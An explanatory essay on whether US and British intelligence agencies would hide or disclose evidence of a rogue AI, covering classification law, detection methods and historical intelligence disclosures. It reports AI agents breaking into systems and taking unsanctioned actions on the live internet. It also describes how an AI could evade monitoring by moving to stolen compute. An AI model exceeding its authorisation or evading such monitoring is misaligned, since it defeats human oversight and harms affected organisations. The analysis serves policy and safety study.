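# Whether intelligence agencies would hide or disclose evidence of rogue AI

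## What a sighting would be and how official secrecy works

Intelligence agencies gather information that its owners haven't shared, and they keep most of it secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and defends US government systems. GCHQ does both jobs in Britain. Because these agencies constantly watch foreign networks, one of them could be the first to notice an AI system running with nobody in charge of it. Officials would then have to decide whether to tell anyone, and whom. Almost nobody has written about that specific decision, so the arguments on each side come from related subjects (official secrecy, government hacking, and the deliberate release of intelligence), and applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

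A rogue AI is an AI system acting in the world outside the control of any developer, operator or user. A sighting is an agency's evidence that a rogue AI exists or has acted.

### What would count as a rogue AI

Specialists more often use the term "loss of control", but disagree about where it begins. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions. Some require a system more intelligent than any human, while others require only that it be sufficiently capable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows that people might regain control, while the International AI Safety Report describes a state with no clear way to regain it. Stix and colleagues proposed sorting events by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss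 of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to stop. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction.

Suppose an intelligence analyst finds a program copying itself between rented servers in a third country, and the program is clearly an AI agent. The analyst cannot tell from the traffic whether a criminal is steering it, or whether its developer could still switch it off. Attribution, the judgement about who or what carried out a cyber operation, normally ends with a named culprit. To attribute this activity to a rogue AI, the agency would need good reason to think that no human is directing it, which is much harder to establish. An agency could plausibly hold evidence for months that fits a rogue AI and a careful human operator equally well.

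The evidence may also arrive in pieces. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses a method borrowed from intelligence analysts, who use it to warn of attacks. It lists behaviours to watch for, such as deception and acquiring resources without authorisation, and sets warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1 the behaviours appear only in research and controlled tests. At level 3 they recur across several real deployments, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. An agency using this kind of scale would grow more suspicious over time, and there might be no single day on which it "saw" a rogue AI.

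Some of what the public now calls rogue AI falls short of the definition. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes three types: agents breaking into other people's systems, agents breaking out of their own confinement, and full escape. The first two had happened by October 2026, while full escape remained hypothetical. OpenAI's agents did the first two when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The harder case, which matters most here, is a self-sustaining rogue AI, a system that finds its own computing power and keeps running after its developer has lost control of it.

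### How an agency might come to see one

The most obvious way for an agency to spot a rogue AI is through a foreign network it has tapped. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists about how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control. The interviewees had most confidence in watching traffic to the cloud providers that run large models, a method close to signals intelligence (the interception of communications). An agent does its reasoning on such a model, so unless it has suitable hardware of its own, it sends a request to one of a small number of companies at every step. Encryption hides the content of the request but not its timing, volume or destination, so an agency with access to the network might notice an office printer server constantly exchanging data with an AI provider. The method weakens if the agent runs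 a model on machines it has taken over, because it then stops sending those requests. The paper also warns that many of the most telling records, such as the providers' internal logs, are closed to outsiders. An agency might obtain them by spying or by asking for them.

An agency might instead find the agent, or traces of it, on a victim's machines. This is reasonably likely if the victim is a government department, because the NSA does defensive work. According to Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026), researchers found failed attempts to hack government websites in the two countries. The evidence pointed to Google and OpenAI agents, but the researchers could not say with confidence who was responsible. In cases like this, the agency is not the only one with evidence, because the owner of the machines also has the logs, and a security firm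 hired by the owner may have them too.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control, as Stix and colleagues noted. The reports go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from California's public records rules. A company might also call a federal agency on its own initiative, particularly if it had lost a model and wanted help finding it.

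Last, a person inside a foreign laboratory might tell an intelligence officer that the laboratory has lost control of a system. This could be the best evidence, since an insider may know that the developers have tried to shut the system down and failed, which no traffic can show. It could also get somebody imprisoned or killed.

Secrecy rules depend partly on how information was obtained. If the NSA learned by tapping a cable that an agent was running on hijacked servers in a third country, disclosing this could expose the tap, so the NSA would have grounds to keep it secret. If the same information came from an informant in a laboratory where only six people knew it, publishing it would narrow the search for the informant to those six. But if the owner of the servers found the agent, the owner could publish the whole story right away. So could volunteers like those described in Axios' *Researchers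 playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), who say they traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites.

Governments also publish such evidence when it doesn't come from spying. On 28 July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. It had run a cyber security challenge for AI agents 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet, for a total of 19 actions. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and later published the figures. The story embarrassed AISI, but the evidence came from its own computers, so publishing it revealed no intelligence source.

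### What silence can show

No intelligence agency has publicly confirmed a self-sustaining rogue AI. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that nobody had confirmed any real-world case of loss of control. In October, after the Hugging Face break-in, Sourbut still treated full escape as hypothetical.

The silence of intelligence agencies is some evidence that none has seen a rogue AI, but its strength depends on how likely an agency would be to keep a sighting secret. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that an agency has seen one. If an agency would keep a sighting secret 90% of the time, hearing nothing should lower that estimate only to about 9%. If it would keep a sighting secret 20% of the time, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 2%.

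### How the United States classifies information

Classification is the official marking that makes it an offence or a breach of duty to disclose information to unauthorised people. In the United States, the system rests almost wholly on presidential orders. The most notable exception is nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute, according to Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026). Other statutes set criminal penalties, including one specifically for disclosing classified information about communications intelligence.

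President Obama set the current classification rules in Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009). The order was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, wrote in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the rules "are defined by Executive Order 13526". Individual sections may have been amended by then.

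Under the order an official may classify a piece of information for the first time only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has "original classification authority". The president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates have it, and they can delegate it in writing to named people or posts.
2. The US government owns the information, controls it, or produced it (or had someone produce it).
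3. The information falls under one of eight headings in section 1.4.
4. The official decides that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The server owner in the example above can publish because of the second condition. The owner's logs don't belong to the government, though an NSA analysis of them would.

None of the eight headings mentions AI, but a sighting could fit several. "Intelligence sources or methods" covers the tap and the informant. Others cover foreign relations, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. So even a sighting with a harmless origin could qualify for classification because of its content, if an official could describe the damage that publication would do.

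The expected damage also determines the classification level. "Confidential" is for information whose disclosure could cause damage, "Secret" for serious damage, and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. Because the level depends on the harm from disclosure, a rogue AI's danger would not by itself justify marking a report about it Top Secret. Officials are supposed to leave information unclassified when there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, and to choose the lower level when the doubt is about the level. Classification normally lasts 10 years, or up to 25 if the official thinks the information is sensitive enough, and protection for a human source's identity can last longer.

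The analyst who first sees the traffic would probably not make an original classification decision. People who write reports from classified material carry its markings forward, which the order calls derivative classification, and follow guides that set out in advance how to mark each type of information. They need no original classification authority to do this. For 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, ISOO counted 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The underlying data were poor, but the ratio is more than 800 to one. A report of a rogue AI based on a Top Secret intercept would most likely be marked Top Secret because the intercept was, before anyone had asked whether the public ought to know. Disclosing it would then require someone senior to act.

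Two provisions favor disclosure. Section 1.7 forbids officials to classify information, or to keep it classified, in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to "a person, organization, or agency". Read literally, this covers an AI company as much as the NSA. An official therefore could not lawfully classify a sighting to spare a government contractor embarrassment over the rogue system's escape.

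Section 1.7 is about motives, but a sighting from a tapped cable comes with a good reason for secrecy, so an official who was mainly worried about embarrassment would never need to mention embarrassment. Staff with access can challenge a marking they think improper, and the order protects them from retribution for doing so. ISOO reported that the interagency panel that hears their final appeals had more than 1,200 cases waiting, over half of them because an agency had missed its deadlines. With that backlog, the panel seems unlikely to rule quickly enough to help while a rogue AI is spreading.

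Section 3.1(d) is more promising. Under it, information that still meets every test for secrecy should be disclosed in "exceptional cases," when the public interest in disclosure outweighs the need for protection. A rogue AI loose on the world's networks seems clearly exceptional. But the head of the agency concerned or its senior classification official decides at their own discretion, and disclosure could expose their agency's own wiretap or informant. The provision gives nobody a right to challenge the decision in court.

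Others can also release secrets. The Director of National Intelligence, whose office (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies, can declassify material about intelligence sources, methods or activities after consulting the head of the agency that produced it. The president can overrule everyone. *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that President Trump gave one of his officials the same freedom to declassify in July 2026. It also reports a former official's warning that careless use of this freedom could ruin hacking tools, strain foreign relationships and get people killed. A president who wanted to publish a sighting could do so the same day. Whether a president would want to depends more on politics than on the rules.

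### The British rules

In Britain, disclosure is governed by a criminal statute, the Official Secrets Act 1989. Under section 1, a member of the security and intelligence services commits an offence by disclosing any information about security or intelligence without lawful authority, whether or not the disclosure does harm. For most other officials and for government contractors, prosecutors must show that the disclosure was damaging. The maximum sentence is two years. The Act has no counterpart to section 3.1(d), and in 2002, in the case of the former MI5 officer David Shayler, the House of Lords held that it offers no public interest defence. A GCHQ analyst who told a newspaper about a rogue AI could not argue in defence that the disclosure served the public interest. Authorised disclosure is lawful, so in practice agency heads and ministers decide whether to disclose.

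British governments also respond to questions about intelligence by saying they will "neither confirm nor deny" a claim. They do this even when the true answer is no, because if they denied some claims, people would take every later refusal to answer as confirmation. If they apply this policy consistently, a refusal to comment on rogue AI is not evidence either way.

### Who might be told

Between total silence and a press conference there are many stopping places, and "hide or disclose" is too crude a description of the choice.

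Without making a sighting public, an agency could put it in a compartment, which restricts it to people on a named list and keeps it from other colleagues, even those with a Top Secret clearance. It could also brief the president, or in Britain the prime minister, and inform the intelligence committees of Congress. The National Security Act of 1947 requires the executive to keep those committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but it is arguable how soon that duty would apply, because a rogue AI is something an agency has discovered rather than something it is doing. Members who were told could not lawfully repeat it in public.

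Allies would probably learn of a sighting early, because the United States and Britain share much of their intercepted material with each other and with Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Sharing spreads the knowledge but also limits what the recipients can disclose. Under the American order, officials must presume that unauthorised disclosure of a foreign government's information causes damage. They must also protect the information at least as strictly as that government requires, so British conditions would apply to a sighting that GCHQ passed to the NSA.

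Telling the affected companies would probably do the most practical good. The cloud provider hosting the agent could cut it off, and the developer of the underlying model could look for the leak. Neither needs to know how the agency found out, so a tearline, a version of a secret report that gives the finding but omits how it was obtained, might be enough. A government could do all this without telling the public, and people would disagree about whether that was responsible handling or a cover-up.

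An official might also brief a reporter anonymously, with or without permission. The public then hears a claim that it cannot check and that the government can disown. Outsiders can test the finding and act on it only if a named agency makes a statement, preferably with some technical evidence.

### Four views

There are roughly four views on how far along this range a sighting would move. Few of the people who lean towards them have discussed rogue AI specifically, so their leanings are inferred from what they say about other secrets.

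Serving and former intelligence officers tend to think that an agency would stay silent to protect its sources and methods (the people, devices and techniques it uses to gather intelligence), and many of them think it would be right to. Critics of government hacking, many of them security researchers, expect an agency to stay silent for a less defensible reason, which is to keep using whatever software flaws and network access the sighting involved. Campaigners against excessive secrecy, including Harper, suspect that governments classify things to escape scrutiny, and would look for the political damage that admitting an AI had escaped would cause. A fourth view, that agencies would disclose the sighting, appeals most to officials and scholars impressed by what the United States and Britain did before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when they published intelligence about the coming attack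 that they would once have kept secret.

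## The view that agencies would stay silent to protect sources and methods

An agency that has tapped a foreign cable can keep reading the traffic only while the cable's owner doesn't know. Suppose the agency announces that an AI agent has been running since March on hijacked servers in some country, and gives enough detail for people to believe it. Officials there will try to work out how the agency knew. If the detail passed through only two places, they will search both and find the tap. The agency can't take the announcement back, but it could have waited a month and published then.

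In 1986 a private diplomatic complaint led East German officials to guess at how the US had obtained its intelligence. On 27 March the US State Department told East Germany's envoy in Washington that Libyans were plotting an attack in West Berlin, and demanded that his government restrain them. The day before, the NSA had reported a decoded Libyan message about the plot. The East Germans concluded that the Americans had an agent among the plotters. This story comes from the files of the Stasi, East Germany's security service, as relayed in a once-secret NSA history, Johnson (1999), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*. The National Archives has since released a fuller text. According to US officials, there was no agent, so the East Germans had guessed the wrong method.

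Defenders of secrecy add that a source protects the public as well as the agency. The wiretap that revealed one rogue AI might later reveal another, or the same one after it has moved, or a missile sale or an assassination plot. The people those later warnings would save can't argue for keeping the wiretap secret, because they don't know they will need it. On this view, an agency is sometimes right to stay silent about a sighting, because it gives up one warning now to preserve several later ones.

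### What the law and allies require

An American statute, reproduced on FindLaw, makes the Director of National Intelligence "responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods from unauthorized disclosure". The Director can authorise a disclosure, so the statute doesn't forbid publishing a sighting of rogue AI.

The duty to protect sources and methods does favor public silence, though. According to govinfo's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*, the Director must also supply intelligence to the president, the heads of departments, senior military commanders, Congress, and "such other persons" as the Director thinks appropriate. The Director could choose to include the public. But a Director who briefed the president and Congress and otherwise said nothing would have little to explain, while one who published a sighting and lost a source would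 have to explain how this was consistent with an express legal duty.

Allies also limit what an agency can disclose. Intelligence services share material on the understanding that the recipient won't pass it on or publish it without the supplier's consent. A service that broke this rule might get less from its partners afterwards, and they could hold back without saying so. American agencies treat each other similarly. Even when one finds a threat to someone's life in another's report, it normally refers the matter to the agency that wrote the report, which decides whether to warn the person.

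### The incentives on officials

Individual officials also have personal reasons to keep information secret. Jack Teixeira, an airman who posted secret documents in an online chat group, was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2024, whereas an official who stamps a harmless report Secret commits no crime. President Obama's order on classification allows agencies to discipline people for overclassifying, but they rarely do. The rule for junior staff is "stamp, stamp, stamp", a phrase that *AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024) quotes from the late senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Senior officials seem to be just as cautious. *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024) reports that when the Biden White House asked to release selected secrets, the intelligence officers who had classified them were "loath to declassify them".

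It is hard to say how much secrecy this adds. ISOO counts classification decisions each year, but Aftergood (2006) pointed out that these counts can't be used to assess how many of the decisions were wrong. Two insiders have offered guesses, neither based on a random sample. Carol Haave, then a senior Pentagon security official, told a congressional hearing in 2004 that perhaps half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, thought that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret.

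Inspections give firmer but narrower evidence. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes inspections of nine of the guides that tell staff what to classify. Eight fell short of the rules in some way. Three either gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much to the user's judgement. All nine came from the Commerce Department, the State Department and a Pentagon research agency, so they are weak evidence about the NSA.

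Secrecy can also last long after the threat has passed. The 9/11 Commission wrote a 7,000-word summary of the al-Qaeda material in the president's daily intelligence briefings from the three years before the attacks, and wanted it published. The summary was still classified more than two decades later, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The board, which advises the president and Congress on declassification, has repeatedly asked for its release. If agencies treat evidence of rogue AI the same way, the public might not see it until around 2050.

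### Weighing a warning against a source

A simple inequality captures the choice. Publishing is worthwhile when

p × H > q × V

Here H is the harm that a successful warning would avert, and p is the chance that people act on the warning in time. V is the future value of the source, and q is the chance that publishing destroys the source. Because q includes only losses caused by publication, it is small if the source would probably have been lost anyway.

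Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rogue AI will do $1 billion of damage unless somebody stops it, and that an announcement by the agency has a 30% chance of leading someone to stop it. The expected benefit of the announcement is $300 million. The tap that revealed the AI is worth $300 million in future intelligence, and the announcement has a 50% chance of exposing it, so the expected cost is $150 million. The agency should publish because the expected benefit is larger than the expected cost.

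But the $300 million benefit goes to hospitals, banks and other would-be victims, most of whom will never know. The agency gets some credit for a good warning and avoids some blame, which might be worth a tenth as much to it, or $30 million. Since it would lose a tap worth $150 million, it keeps quiet.

With these numbers, publishing is in the public's interest whenever the AI threatens more than $500 million of damage, but in the agency's interest only above $5 billion. Between those figures, the agency stays silent when it should publish, even if its staff are all honest and competent. Economists would call this an externality, as when a factory doesn't pay for the damage from its smoke.

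A defender of secrecy can accept this calculation but dispute its inputs. If the tap is the only way to follow the AI from one country to the next, it may be worth $900 million. Silence would then be right for the public as well, because disclosure would have an expected cost of $450 million and a benefit of $300 million. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because only the agency knows what the tap produces, and the agency has a reason to overstate the tap's value.

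The inequality also suggests that presidents will disclose more than agencies would, since a president answers to voters for the damage. This matches Johnson's complaint that the Reagan White House of the 1980s treated the loss of sources as "less important than the foreign policy gains". But weighing sources against other national interests is part of a president's job. Two of the cases Johnson had in mind are among the best evidence of the harm disclosure does.

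### The Korean airliner, 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace with 269 people aboard. American and Japanese listening posts had recorded the fighter pilot's radio messages. The Soviet government at first denied knowing what had happened to the plane. President Reagan played part of the recording on television, and his ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, played it at the United Nations. On 6 September the Soviet government admitted that its forces had shot the airliner down.

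In the text that the National Archives released, the NSA historian Johnson judged that the voice tapes and flight tracking, considered alone, had done "virtually no damage". The Soviets had known for years what the Americans could hear, so q in the inequality was close to zero.

Kirkpatrick played the Japanese copy of the tape because the sound was better, and this exposed the NSA's partnership with a Japanese signals agency that had wanted no publicity. The Japanese agency then received instructions that "hamstrung it in future cases of this nature", and the relationship suffered at least until the Cold War ended. These details come from a leaked internal NSA article of 2006, which The Intercept published as *Back in Time* (2019). The article draws mostly on Johnson's history, so it isn't an independent source. Johnson thought that White House officials did more harm by continuing to leak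 after the tapes were released, but censors have removed the specifics.

The Washington Post column *Japan Discloses Soviet Dialogue On Downed Jet* (1984) was gloomier. It credited the decision to Japan's prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, and reported that he had acted "at serious cost" to his intelligence agencies, but did not say what they had lost. The two accounts may not conflict, since the publicity could have harmed Japan's agencies while American interception continued much as before. Johnson is the better authority on whether the source survived, because he had access to NSA records and worked for an institution with good reason to complain of any loss.

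The column also shows a limit to the rule about allies' consent. Nakasone could agree to the release on Japan's behalf and get the diplomatic credit, but the signals agency had to deal with the consequences.

### The Libyan messages, 1986

The other case, the bombing of La Belle, went worse. La Belle was a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers. The bomb exploded in the early hours of 5 April 1986, killing an American soldier and a Turkish woman and injuring about 230 people. A second soldier died later. The NSA had three relevant Libyan messages. One, from late March, concerned an attack on Americans by the Libyan mission in East Berlin. Another, on 4 April, told Libyans to watch for results the next morning. In the third, sent after the explosion, the mission reported success and boasted that nobody could detect Libya's part in it.

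American aircraft bombed Libya on 14 April. That evening President Reagan described all three messages on television, including their dates and whether Tripoli had sent or received them. He called the evidence "irrefutable". Anyone listening in Tripoli could work out that the Americans were reading Libyan ciphers. Four days later Tripoli ordered its posts abroad to stop using the ciphers, according to the history in the National Archives.

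The Libyan case is the clearest support in the record for the view that disclosure destroys sources, but it doesn't show how much of the effect was due to Reagan's speech. A magazine had hinted on 7 April, a week before the speech, that the Americans were reading Libya's messages. The Financial Times published more details three days after the speech. Libya could have acted on any or all of these disclosures.

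It is also unclear how long the loss lasted. Johnson reports that the NSA later followed the movements of the Libyan intelligence officers charged with the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing, so it had not lost all its coverage of Libya. A larger secret was also at risk. Libya was a customer of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned and had rigged. Reagan "appears to have jeopardized" that operation, according to Washington Post reporting from 2020 quoted in Intel Today's *On This Day — President Ronald Reagan announces economic sanctions against Libya* (2024). Ten years after the speech, Der Spiegel (1996) cited his "irrefutable" evidence as a reason to suspect the company's machines. Even so, the CIA kept the operation going until 2018. The speech seems to have deprived the NSA of a valuable stream of messages within days, and to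 have damaged the method behind it without ending it.

The NSA's reaction also did harm. Its operations chief suspended reporting on terrorism until the agency had a new security system. The NSA then created a compartment called Spectre, whose reports went out only on paper to a fixed list of readers. The State Department and White House staff complained that Spectre was slow and covered harmless reports, and the NSA had to loosen its rules. After a badly handled disclosure about rogue AI, an agency might similarly tell fewer people inside government about the next sighting.

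West Germany immediately challenged the evidence Reagan disclosed, and some of the NSA's own experts came to share its doubts, according to Hersh's *Target Qaddafi*. Reagan had revealed enough to alert Libya but hadn't published the messages themselves, which might have persuaded the sceptics. In 2001, a Berlin court found that Libyan agents had been behind the bombing.

### When the camera is the secret

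Agencies sometimes keep an image secret even when the object in it is harmless. In 2022 the US Navy refused to release more videos of unidentified flying objects, arguing that they could give adversaries information about its operations, vulnerabilities or capabilities. Even a video of a party balloon shows how far away a camera can follow a small object, how sharply, and in what light. The Navy had released three earlier clips, but it explained that these had already leaked and the press had covered them at length, so official release did no further harm.

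An agency could say that releasing evidence of a rogue AI would expose its sources and methods. Even if nothing about the agent is secret, a log of its traffic shows where the agency was listening and since when. The claim would often be true, but an agency with other reasons to keep quiet could also make it, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

### An AI that can read the news

The target in each of these cases was a government, except in the Navy's case, which had no particular target. A rogue AI might also be monitoring the agency. Suppose the agency has been tracking the AI through its requests to a commercial AI provider. If the AI reads that someone has detected it this way, it could switch to a model running on stolen machines, and the requests would stop. Tripoli needed four days to change its communications, but software could do it in minutes and could also copy itself elsewhere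 before anyone shut down the first servers.

A rogue AI might also be good at inferring what an announcement omits. Klein warned that foreign governments could use language models to guess the redacted words in declassified documents. The size of a redaction shows the length of the missing text, and a model trained on many releases could learn habits of phrasing that officials don't know they have. Later models may be able to recover text that current ones can't. Klein was thinking of China and Russia, but a capable rogue AI would have the same skills and a more direct interest in the redacted text.

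An agency has good reason to keep a sighting secret for a while. If it is helping a cloud provider find every copy of an agent, an announcement could warn the agent, just as announcing a police raid would warn the suspects. This argument weakens once the copies are gone, or once it is clear that nobody can find them all. It also assumes that the agent follows the news, recognises itself in it and would react. If the agent already assumes that people are monitoring its traffic, as the Soviets assumed about theirs in 1983, an announcement tells it little. Researchers have published the monitoring methods, so it could easily have read about them. Delay also does irreversible harm if the AI is spreading in the meantime.

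### Separating the finding from its source

Critics of this view reply that it wrongly assumes agencies can't disclose a finding without revealing its source. Agencies routinely separate the two with tearlines, which are sanitised versions of secret reports. In September 2023 American intelligence agencies saw Serbian troops massing near Kosovo. White House staff edited the details to hide the source, the office of the Director of National Intelligence cleared the result, and two days later a spokesman told reporters about the artillery, tanks and infantry. Within days the troops were pulling back, though European governments had also been applying pressure. Calabresi reports that the White House learned to ask for single facts and maps because they were easier to clear than whole reports. These requests were part of a programme that grew out of the intelligence releases before Russia's invasion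 of Ukraine.

In an earlier example from the NSA's history, American officials studied intercepts about the Abu Nidal Organization, a Palestinian terrorist group, and published a small book in the 1980s describing how the group worked. The State Department gave the book to foreign governments, which closed the group's offices across Europe. Abu Nidal wrongly concluded that his own people had betrayed him, and he had many of them killed. Nothing in the history suggests that he suspected his communications, so the source was safe.

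The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's 2015 directive *Duty to Warn* (ICD 191) requires an American intelligence agency that acquires "credible and specific" information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping to warn the intended victim or whoever protects them. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans, and threats against buildings and businesses. Where possible, the agency should write an unclassified tearline, a version that leaves out sources and methods, and it can deliver the warning anonymously if nothing else will protect the source. One senior officer confirms that the threat is specific enough for a useful warning, and a different one rules on any waiver. If it is unclear whether the threat meets the standard and no ground for a waiver applies, the agency must warn.

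Under the directive's waivers, an agency need not warn a victim if doing so would "unduly endanger" its sources and methods, or those of a foreign government that supplied the information. The agency must record its reasons, but the directive gives victims no right to sue. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, a lawsuit sought records of whether American agencies had warned him. The CIA, the FBI, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence refused to confirm or deny that they had any such records, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"*.

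The duty also covers few of the things a rogue AI might do. emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks* (2015) raised the question of cyberattacks as soon as the directive appeared. As written, the directive covers a cyberattack only if it threatens someone's life, body or liberty. That excludes an agent stealing money or computing power, but probably includes one about to disable a hospital's ventilators. Lawyers might argue over whether software can commit an "intentional killing", which the directive defines as a deliberate one, but its definition of serious bodily injury doesn't mention intent.

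The best-known warning of this kind went to Russia. On 7 March 2024 the American embassy in Moscow publicly told US citizens to avoid concerts and other large gatherings for 48 hours, because extremists had imminent plans to attack such events. American officials also warned the Russian government in private, and reportedly named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside the city, as a possible target. On 19 March President Putin dismissed the Western warnings as blackmail. Three days later Islamic State gunmen killed more than 140 people at the hall.

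This case is encouraging for the argument about sources. The United States gave a specific warning to a hostile government with excellent spies, and no loss of a source has become public, although one could have stayed secret. The warning failed at p, the chance that anyone acts. Russia's foreign intelligence chief later complained that the information had been too general to use. He had an obvious motive to say so, but the more detail an agency removes from a tearline, the harder the warning is to use and the easier it is to disbelieve.

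A confidential channel avoids some of this, since the recipient can see more than the public would. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019), a study of how governments report one another's secret nuclear work, argues that governments often want to expose a violation but hold back for fear of revealing how they found it, and that an international body able to keep secrets can solve the problem. According to PoliSciData's summary of the paper, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shared more intelligence when the agency got better at protecting it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Nuclear inspection also changed in other ways after the 1991 Gulf War, so better secrecy may not be the only cause. Sharing intelligence this way also gives governments with good intelligence some leverage over a body that is supposed to be neutral. *International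 Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) describes such sharing as risky for both sides but critical to verifying arms control agreements.

This works partly because the IAEA can send inspectors to a site and publish what they find without revealing the original tip. AI has no comparable inspectorate, but a cloud provider could play a similar part. After a private tip, it could find the agent in its own logs and announce the discovery as its own.

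The invented figures from earlier show how much difference this could make. The agency still gets a tenth of the public benefit and bears the whole loss of the source. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| What the agency does | Expected public benefit (p × H) | Expected loss of the source (q × V) | Benefit the agency feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes in full | 0.30 × 1,000 = 300 | 0.50 × 300 = 150 | 30 |
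| Publishes a tearline | 0.25 × 1,000 = 250 | 0.10 × 300 = 30 | 25 |
| Gives a tearline to the provider privately | 0.60 × 1,000 = 600 | 0.05 × 300 = 15 | 60 |

The private warning is most likely to succeed here because the provider can act directly and the agent gets no notice. It is also the only option a self-interested agency would choose. The public tearline would be well worth issuing, but the agency narrowly prefers silence to it. Different numbers would give different answers, but the general pattern seems plausible. Concern for sources is a much stronger reason to avoid a public statement than a private warning, so an agency that behaved as this view predicts might still do a good deal to stop the AI.

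### Where separation fails

A tearline protects a source only if the finding could have come from somewhere else. It would barely protect an informant in a laboratory where only six people knew the secret. It would help to wait until more people knew, or to find a second source that the agency didn't mind exposing. Before the invasion of Ukraine, American officials found commercial satellite photographs that showed the same troops as their spy satellites, but commercial photographs won't show the inside of a laboratory.

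A more useful warning can also be more likely to expose its source. If an agency detects a rogue AI agent by tapping a cable, a general warning that AI agents may be misusing cloud services protects the tap but is too vague to help anyone. A provider needs an account, an address or a time to find the agent, and a precise time may show a hostile government which cable to inspect. The agency can limit the damage by telling one trusted company, but there may be no safe recipient if the servers belong to a company that answers to that government.

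Rogue AI poses a difficulty that troop movements don't. An agency can describe what the AI is doing from evidence that many people could hold, such as traffic records or the victim's own logs. To show that no human is directing it, the agency would need something more, perhaps an intercepted message in which the AI's developers admit that they can't shut it down. That evidence would reveal the most about the source, so an editor would cut it first. The agency could easily end up publishing a routine security alert that lists the AI's addresses for companies to block but doesn't mention that the AI is out of anyone's control.

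## The view that agencies would stay silent to keep an offensive advantage

An agency worried only about its sources can still privately warn a cloud provider, which can then shut the rogue AI down. Some critics of government hacking would expect agencies to withhold even that warning. The NSA and GCHQ break into foreign networks as well as listening in on them, and they might learn a great deal from an AI that does the same. They could lose that chance if they warned the provider, because it might shut the AI down.

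### What a hacking agency could gain

Suppose the NSA finds a rogue AI agent that has spent two months moving through government networks in the Middle East. The agent has used several zero-days, software flaws that the makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. By recording the agent's traffic, the NSA could work out how the attacks operate and reuse them. The NSA may have had its own tools copied this way. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that by March 2016 a Chinese espionage group called Buckeye was using versions of tools widely attributed to the NSA, months before the tools were leaked. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them after catching an attack in progress.

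The agent's access could be worth more than its tools. If it is copying a ministry's files to a server that the NSA can read, the NSA gets the files without breaking into the ministry. The NSA might also want the model. An agent that runs its model on hijacked machines has to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) there, and anyone who breaks into those machines could copy them. If the model were a foreign laboratory's best, the NSA would learn how advanced that laboratory was.

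The NSA might also stay silent to protect its own access. It may already have software on the same ministry's network. If it announces that an AI has got in, the ministry will call investigators, who may find the NSA's software while looking for the AI.

Some of these gains would justify only a short silence. Once the agency has copied the model and recorded the attacks, it can raise the alarm and keep both, although the attacks will gradually stop working as companies fix the flaws. But the ministry's files stop coming as soon as somebody stops the agent, so an agency that wanted to keep receiving them would have to leave the agent running.

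This changes the result of the earlier invented example, in which a self-interested agency was willing to warn a cloud provider privately. The warning was worth $60 million to the agency and cost it $15 million in expected damage to its source. If the agency also expects to collect $100 million worth of intelligence by watching the agent, and the warning has a 60% chance of ending that collection, the warning costs it another $60 million. The total cost of $75 million now exceeds the $60 million benefit, so the agency stays silent, although the warning would be worth $600 million to the public. A tearline wouldn't change this, because the agency wants the agent to keep going.

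### How the United States decides what to do with a software flaw

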